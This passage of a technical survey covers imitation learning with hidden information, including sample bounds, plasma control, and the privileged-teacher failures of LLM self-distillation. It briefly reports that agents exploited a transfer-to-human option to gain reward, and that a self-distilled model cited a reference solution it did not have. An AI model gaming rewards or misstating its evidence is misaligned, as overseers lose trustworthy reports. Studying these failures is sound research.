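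This method keeps a single estimate of the state, so it doesn't handle uncertainty that remains after the whole history. Cai and colleagues have a second result for problems where every observation gives some information about the state but may leave doubt. They use γ, as before, for how well the observations separate the states. Their algorithm explores the simulator, estimates the transition and observation probabilities, and computes an approximate belief from a long enough window. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

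(S²AH²O + S³AH²) / ε² + S⁴A²H⁶O / (εγ²)

episodes to bring the average error in the belief down to ε.

The guarantee holds for any policy that uses the same window, so the belief stays accurate on histories the learner itself produces. A belief trained only on an expert's recordings has no such guarantee. However, the formula is extremely pessimistic. For a problem about as small as the tiger problem, with two states, three actions, two observations, ten steps, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 6 billion episodes. It is still useful because it shows that the requirement grows polynomially, whereas the best known requirement for these problems without access to the state grows faster than any polynomial.

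### Copying what the expert's actions are worth

An expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and a clone has to learn those choices. Value-based imitation avoids this by trying to match only the expert's return. In July 2026, Viano and colleagues showed that this can greatly reduce what the learner has to represent, but only if the learner can query the expert in situations it reaches itself.

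Their algorithm, OVI, starts with a set of candidate value functions, one of which is the expert's Q(s, a) (the future reward if the expert takes over after action a). OVI learns a policy for one time step at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far to reach step h, and ask the expert what it would do there.
2. Choose the candidate Q that makes the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
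3. Shift the learner's policy towards actions with a high value under that Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, average the resulting policies, and move on to step h + 1.

The learner never sees a reward. It becomes hard to beat under every candidate value function, and so under the true one. The number of expert queries is at most about

H⁵ · q⁴ · ln A · ln(N/δ) / ε⁴

where q is the largest possible total reward and N is now the number of candidate value functions. With H = 10, q = 1, four actions, 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 14 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. A variant brings it down to about a million queries but still needs billions of practice runs. Neither figure depends on the number of states.

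Recorded demonstrations alone can't achieve this. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, where any offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to X/ε, where X is the number of states. Knowing the exact reward function isn't enough either, even with interaction, because it doesn't show which actions lead to the rewarding states.

The researchers tested OVI on four small control tasks. The expert's network had 64 units per layer, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with two units. On a separate artificial problem, it matched the expert's return, although its behaviour remained as different from the expert's as before.

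That difference could matter for safety. If two routes earn the same reward but one passes closer to people, a value-based learner may take either, regardless of which the expert preferred. The cloning bound covers collisions even if the reward doesn't account for them, while OVI's guarantee covers only the reward used to define its value functions.

OVI's guarantee also assumes full observation. In the tiger problem, the value of opening a door depends on where the tiger is, so a learner that can't see the tiger can't represent the value function of an expert who sees it.

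### Controlling a plasma from four sensors

Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov–Poisson equations*, prove a guarantee for a learner that observes much less than its expert. They study nuclear fusion, where a hot gas of charged particles has to remain stable. Its stability depends on how fast the particles are moving at each point, but practical sensors measure only coarser quantities such as density.

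The expert has access to the full distribution of positions and velocities. It calculates the electric field inside the plasma and applies an equal and opposite one. The learner has to predict this response from recent noisy density readings. The expert waits briefly before acting, which gives the learner time to collect its first readings.

The energy of the plasma's electric field at time t, when the learner is in control, is at most

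c₁e^(−c₂t) + c₃(t) · [r + √(ln M / n) + ε]

The first term is the expert's own limit, which shrinks over time. Inside the brackets, r is the smallest average squared error that any available policy can achieve from the sensor readings, n is the number of simulated expert runs, and M is the number of policies needed to approximate all the available ones to within ε. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the middle term but leaves r unchanged. The factor c₃(t) may grow exponentially, so the guarantee is useful only for a limited time. Xia and colleagues leave open whether this growth is avoidable.

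They also bound r. The part of the bound due to sensor noise is proportional to

σ² · (entropy + ln(T/ε)) / (k · m)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, T the length of the run, m the number of sensors and k the number of past readings from each. The entropy measures how varied the plasma's starting conditions are. If they are always nearly the same, a few sensors can be enough. A longer history averages out more noise, but old readings say less about the present, so a separate error term grows with k.

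The policies in the proof combine candidate answers using exponential weights, similar to how a belief weights states by how well they explain the observations. The learner does not need to know the distribution of starting conditions in advance.

The simulations used four sensors and 50 past readings from each. Without noise, a controller that used only the latest readings lost control at about time 40, while the learned controller kept the plasma stable until about time 70. With noisy readings, the learned controller did so until about time 50. These tests measure the harmful event itself, although in a simplified one-dimensional plasma. The learner gets its readings regardless of its actions, so it never has to choose an action to gather information.

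### The missing bound for belief-based imitation

These results differ in what they count and in what they allow to be hidden.

| Result | What it bounds | Does it cover hidden information? |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Demonstrations for cloning | Only if learner and expert have the same observations |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Error when no policy matches the expert | Yes, but only relative to the closest available policy |
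| Efroni and colleagues | Samples for reinforcement learning | Yes, if a short history reveals the state |
| Cai and colleagues | Training episodes with access to the state | Yes |
| Viano and colleagues | Expert queries for value-based imitation | No |
| Xia and colleagues | Error after n expert runs | Yes, for one kind of plasma |

Song and colleagues come closest to a general bound for belief-based imitation. They analyse Forward, a relative of DAgger that learns a separate policy for each time step. In their simplified model with predictable dynamics, the number of samples Forward needs to come within ε of its unlimited-data guarantee is polynomial in (AO)ᴸ, H and 1/ε. With four actions and 20 observations, (AO)ᴸ is 512,000 for a window of three and about 260 billion for a window of six. The analysis uses the belief, but the learner still has to learn what to do for each window of observations,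 so it doesn't benefit from the reduction from 1,024 histories to 11 beliefs.

Two of the results can be combined into a partial bound. Suppose the learner uses the method of Cai and colleagues to learn a belief with an average error of at most ε at each step, and then averages a known expert's policy over that belief. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound of Song and colleagues limits the loss to

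2 · (sum of the decodability errors) + Hε

More training episodes reduce only the second term. The first term depends on how much remains uncertain given the learner's history, and it can be large enough to make the bound useless in problems where the learner has to seek information. The combination also requires a simulator that reveals the state and an expert whose policy is available in every state.

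There still appears to be no general bound for a learner like BMIL, which has to learn both its belief and its policy from demonstrations and practice without ever seeing the true state. Such a bound would have to depend on the complexity of the belief update instead of the number of histories. It would also have to measure the belief's error on the histories the learner itself produces, since it acts on those.

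## Do the same failures appear in language models?

A large language model starts out as a behaviour clone. Its first stage of training minimises −ln π(next token | text so far) on text that people wrote, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the history, and each new token is an action. The writers often knew things that had not yet appeared in the text, such as how a proof would end.

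Since early 2026, researchers have also studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the expert is much more obviously privileged. A copy of the model that has seen the answer guides a copy that has not. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, count more than two hundred works on the method and its offshoots, but still class it as a research technique and advise against using it naively in production.

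### A teacher that has read the solution

For a mathematics problem, one round goes as follows:

1. The student copy receives the problem and writes an attempt, which the original version cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher copy receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability to every possible next token, of which there are about 150,000.
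3. The training program computes KL(teacher ‖ student) at each position and averages the results.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the student to reduce this average. The teacher keeps its original weights.

This is DAgger with a privileged expert, because the teacher labels the student's own attempts using a solution the student won't have later. The teacher has more information than the student but, unlike most experts, is no more capable.

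This approach is attractive because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. Robert and Qader report that the original method matched or beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on mathematics. The original method used one short attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a capable enough student could work it out, whereas no amount of thought reveals the tiger in the tiger problem. Written reasoning therefore helps the student find the solution, much as listening helps the tiger agent locate the tiger.

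### The best student is an average

In September 2026, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, derived the best possible student for this loss. Let z be the problem and the attempt so far, R the reference solution, and q the teacher's distribution over the next token. The best student is

p*(token | z) = E[q(token | z, R)]

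where the average runs over the solutions that are possible given z. This is the policy averaging that causes the imitation gap in robots, with the solution in place of the latent state. The loss that remains equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution. For example, if the next digit could equally well be 3 or 7 as far as the student can tell, and the teacher is always certain of the right one, the best student gives each digit 50%. Its loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains.

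Averaging the teacher's outputs over possible solutions removes only what varies with the solution. A teacher that is given the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", whatever the solution is, so a student that learns the average rarely writes them either.

The theorem doesn't describe real training exactly. The usual loss caps each token's contribution, and Hossain and colleagues found that this cap removed at least 94% of the loss's positive part. Some versions also reverse the KL divergence, which makes the best student follow a geometric average of the teacher's distributions.

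### Ten identical bits

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, August 2026) showed that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach nothing. Suppose the task is to write ten identical bits. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds in 2 of 1,024 attempts, or 0.2%. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that bit at every position. On its own, the teacher would write that bit ten times, so it always succeeds.

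When an attempt begins 0, 1, 1, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so at the fourth position the teacher recommends 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The student learns the average, 50–50, which is what it already does. The same holds at every other position, including the tenth, because the student has not yet written the last bit when it chooses each bit. Exact distillation therefore doesn't change the student's policy, and its success rate stays at 2^(1−T) for attempts of T bits.

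The student in this example could succeed every time by repeating its own first bit, so it has all the information it needs. The teacher uses the hidden bit only to keep its choices consistent with each other, and averaging destroys that consistency.

Ordinary cloning would work here because the teacher's own outputs are always ten 0s or ten 1s. A clone trained on them would choose the first bit at random and then repeat it. This latching is the right policy for this task. On-policy training corrects latching when an early action can be wrong, but here it prevents the student from learning to latch.

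### Training away "wait" and "maybe"

The clearest evidence about expressed doubt comes from *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers gave a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (7B) different amounts of help on 100 problems that it usually got wrong. They then counted how many times its responses used any of ten words that often signal uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

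| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The informed model had less to work out, and its output was shorter. Doubt words also became less frequent, falling from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5.

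The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each extreme kind. AIME24 and AIME25 are American math competition exams with 30 problems each, while AMC23 and MATH500 are easier.

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

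Every training answer was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the loss. The middle row shows that fine-tuning on 800 of the model's own answers does little damage by itself. But the helped answers were about a sixth as long, so they left out a lot of working as well as doubt.

On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. When the teacher was given the full solution, which the student could not see, the model's score fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23, though the study does not specify whether these are relative or percentage-point falls. GRPO raised both scores slightly. Giving the teacher the solution without its reasoning reduced the decline. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's made the decline worse, probably because the teacher then became more confident as the student did.

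Kim and colleagues tested whether the words themselves matter by running GRPO with a penalty on every doubt word, even in correct answers. The answers got shorter and the scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is causal evidence that suppressing the words lowers scores, but penalizing a word like "check" may also discourage the model from verifying its work.

The harm depends on the task. Self-distillation had worked well on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem. In the March study, it quickly raised training scores with up to 128 mathematics problems and shortened answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even in training. Its scores on unfamiliar problems dropped at every training-set size, most of all with the smallest sets. A model can do without much searching only when it meets the same kinds of problem again.

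### Eight hundred traces without doubt

A companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removed expressions of doubt from models' reasoning without showing the models a solution. The researchers told each model to reason without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 of its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on them. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME24 problems each model solved in one attempt.

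| Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | 24 (80.0%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 15 (50.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Qwen3 base model, 14B | 5 (16.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Qwen3 base model, 8B | 5 (16.7%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (6.7%) |

With so few problems, any single row is uncertain, but all five models got worse. The comparison has no control group trained on ordinary answers. The March study had one for a 7B model, and that control lost only about 4 points.

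Together the studies make a good case that writing down doubts helps these models reason. Later tokens can depend on an earlier "wait", so the word can prompt a check that would not otherwise happen. Removing such words has much the same effect as removing listening from the tiger agent's recordings, except that the model is checking its own reasoning rather than getting a new observation.

The researchers counted words and correct answers but did not compare stated confidence with accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models became less honest or less well calibrated. Words such as "wait" are a poor measure of confidence anyway. When a reasoning model in the companion study expressed doubt about a step with no visible error, its reasoning was wrong only 24% of the time on average. A model that wrote "wait" at regular intervals might benefit from the extra checks, but the word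 would not show which answers were wrong.

Training can also change a model's words and its probabilities in different ways. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which a self-distilled 8B model had more spread-out token probabilities than one trained with GRPO, yet found fewer distinct ways to solve problems. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. To test calibration directly, researchers could ask the model for a probability with each final answer, before and after training, and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right.

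*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) reports a result that bears on honesty. A self-distilled model justified a step by citing a reference solution, although its input no longer contained one. The model had copied the language of a teacher whose input included the solution, and so made a false claim about its own evidence.

### Changing what the teacher sees

Many of the remedies resemble those for robots. Robert and Qader infer from the robotics work that hidden information is useful to the extent that the student can reconstruct it when acting. They cite a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On a general-knowledge test, students scored 63.0 if the teacher saw nothing extra, 59.5 if it saw the final answer, and 71.3 if it saw hints about the steps.

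Zhang combines a partly informed teacher with a fully informed one. The first sees only the first half of the solution, without the final answer. The second sees everything, and its extra knowledge enters as a scaled correction, or residual:

ln q = ln q_part + λ(ln q_full − ln q_part) − C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the partly informed teacher gives the first one 10% while the fully informed teacher gives it 90%. With λ = 0.6, the student's target is 61%.

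Across seven tests in mathematics, coding, science and medicine, this method averaged 70.3, compared with 67.9 for full information and 65.2 for partial information alone. The improvement in mathematics may be overstated, because the two mathematics scores match the best results from a sweep over λ, and those results came from different values of λ. Zhang also counted shortcuts, in which the model used information that its reasoning had not established. The final count fell from 23 to 18, and the average over 21 checkpoints from about 13 to 7.5.

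Hossain and colleagues change which attempts the student learns from but keep the same loss. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and trains on the shortest one that reached the right answer. The teacher sees another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. On successful attempts, the teacher's hidden information makes little difference, so the student can copy most of the guidance. With 8B models, OASIS gained 3.2 points over the original model on three competitions, while ordinary self-distillation gained 0.1. The advantage shrank to about 1 point when ordinary self-distillation trained for longer on more problems. OASIS also generated about 16 times as many tokens in the 1.7B experiment.

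Feng and colleagues also train the teacher. In their method, PAST, the teacher sees the student's whole attempt as well as the solution. If the attempt was right, the teacher learns to match the student. If it was wrong, the teacher learns to reach the right answer, with a penalty for straying from what the student would write. A 1.7B student averaged 48.4 on three competitions, compared with 42.8 for ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the attempt added only 0.6 points by itself, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. A single run with a 4B model gained less than a point.

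In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) penalise the teacher for moving away from the student, much as student-informed training does for robots. They trained agents to plan trips and handle customer requests, using a stronger model's actions as the hidden information. Their method beat the usual combination of supervised training and reinforcement learning, even when that combination had access to the stronger model's reasoning. However, they removed the customer-service agent's option to transfer a case to a human because models consistently exploited it to gain reward, so the results don't show whether the agents would ask for help when they should.

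When the teacher is a larger model, its lead over the student comes partly from ability and partly from information hidden from the student. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the mistake of treating both as ability "privilege illusion". To separate the two, it gives the teacher and student the same hints and measures how much their probabilities for each token still differ. Dropping the 20% of tokens with the largest remaining differences roughly halved the improvement after 100 training steps, while dropping a random 20% had little effect. The method relies more on the teacher where this difference is large, and it beat ordinary on-policy distillation by an average of 7.5 points across eight tests.

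### When should an agent search?

The remedy closest to a belief state applies to agents that answer questions by searching for documents. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined 396 searches that had helped a student reach the right answer. When they gave the teacher the fact that the student was looking for, the teacher assigned a lower probability to 251 of these searches (63%). This is direct evidence that a privileged teacher can undervalue information gathering.

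Their method, ISA-Distill, estimates how likely the student is to know the fact already. The student answers a fill-in-the-blank question 32 times without searching, and a calibrated function turns the average probability of its answers into a number k between 0 and 1. The teacher then scores the student's action twice, once with the fact in view and once with an instruction to look for evidence. The combined feedback is

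k × (score with the fact) + (1 − k) × (score when seeking evidence)

Suppose a search scores −0.5 when the teacher can see the fact and +0.6 when the teacher is seeking evidence. The feedback is +0.38 if k is 0.2, which encourages the search, and −0.39 if k is 0.9, which discourages it.

Compared with a similar method that always shows the teacher the evidence, the 7B agent searched 2.9% more often on questions that require several facts and 7.2% less often on questions that require one. This is the pattern expected of an agent that searches for information it lacks. The gain in accuracy was small. The agent answered 48.0% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets, compared with 47.6% for the best competing method. With a 3B model, the figures were 43.9% and 42.7%.

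Similar caution applies to most of these scores. Robert and Qader point out that one problem in a 30-problem competition is worth more than 3 points, and that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. They also note that some Qwen models improve even when the training signal is random. Most of the experiments above used Qwen models.

### Errors already in the text

A textbook author who writes "so x must be 12" has usually checked it. A language model trained to imitate textbooks may treat the same sentence as equally reliable when the model itself wrote it, which would be a form of self-delusion. Its errors would then make further errors more likely.

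Hossain and colleagues cut off a model's attempts at various points and had it continue from there, with or without the reference solution. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Continuing from | 1.7B alone | 1.7B with solution | 4B alone | 4B with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a failed attempt | 37% | 77% | 50% | 67% |
| a successful attempt | 95% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Failed attempts come disproportionately from hard problems, so difficulty could explain much of the difference when the model works alone. Difficulty should matter far less when the model can see the solution, yet the 1.7B model still failed 23% of the time after a bad start, compared with 1% after a good one. The bad start itself therefore seems to cause some of the failures, unless the model often ran out of space to finish.

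The companion study by Kim and colleagues cut the same failed attempts at different points, which keeps the set of problems fixed. Their models rarely recovered when they had to keep 90% of an attempt, and recovered more often when they kept only 20%. Adding a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" helped the models recover from around 15% of the failed attempts, and its advantage over simply continuing was largest at the late cuts. The sentence contains no information about the mathematics, so the models could sometimes find the error but did not look for it unprompted.

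Latching would explain this if the models relied too heavily on their earlier steps. The study also cites work, including a 2025 benchmark by Ken Tsui, in which models corrected errors that someone else supplied but missed the same errors in their own output. Latching predicts this difference, but it could also arise because people usually remove their mistakes before publishing, so the training data contain few examples of writers catching their own errors. The failure to recover would then be a case of distribution shift.

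Cloning better examples can help. Fine-tuning on 800 reasoning traces that averaged 77 uses of "wait" per answer raised some models' AIME24 scores by a factor of up to 2.6, though it made others worse. Reasoning models had written these traces without being given the answer, so the traces resemble the recordings of blindfolded demonstrators. The traces show both how to recover from a mistake and that a writer's earlier steps can be wrong. Either explanation therefore predicts an improvement, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

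The bandit learner's most distinctive error was to become more confident in an arm after it failed. Only a model that receives outside feedback, such as an agent that uses tools, can show this error. To test for it, researchers could put the same wrong assumption either in the agent's own earlier text or in a user's message, then have a tool return the same contradictory result several times. If the agent became more confident only when the assumption was in its own text, that would be strong evidence of latching. If it ignored the result equally in both cases, a lack of training on errors would be the more likely cause.
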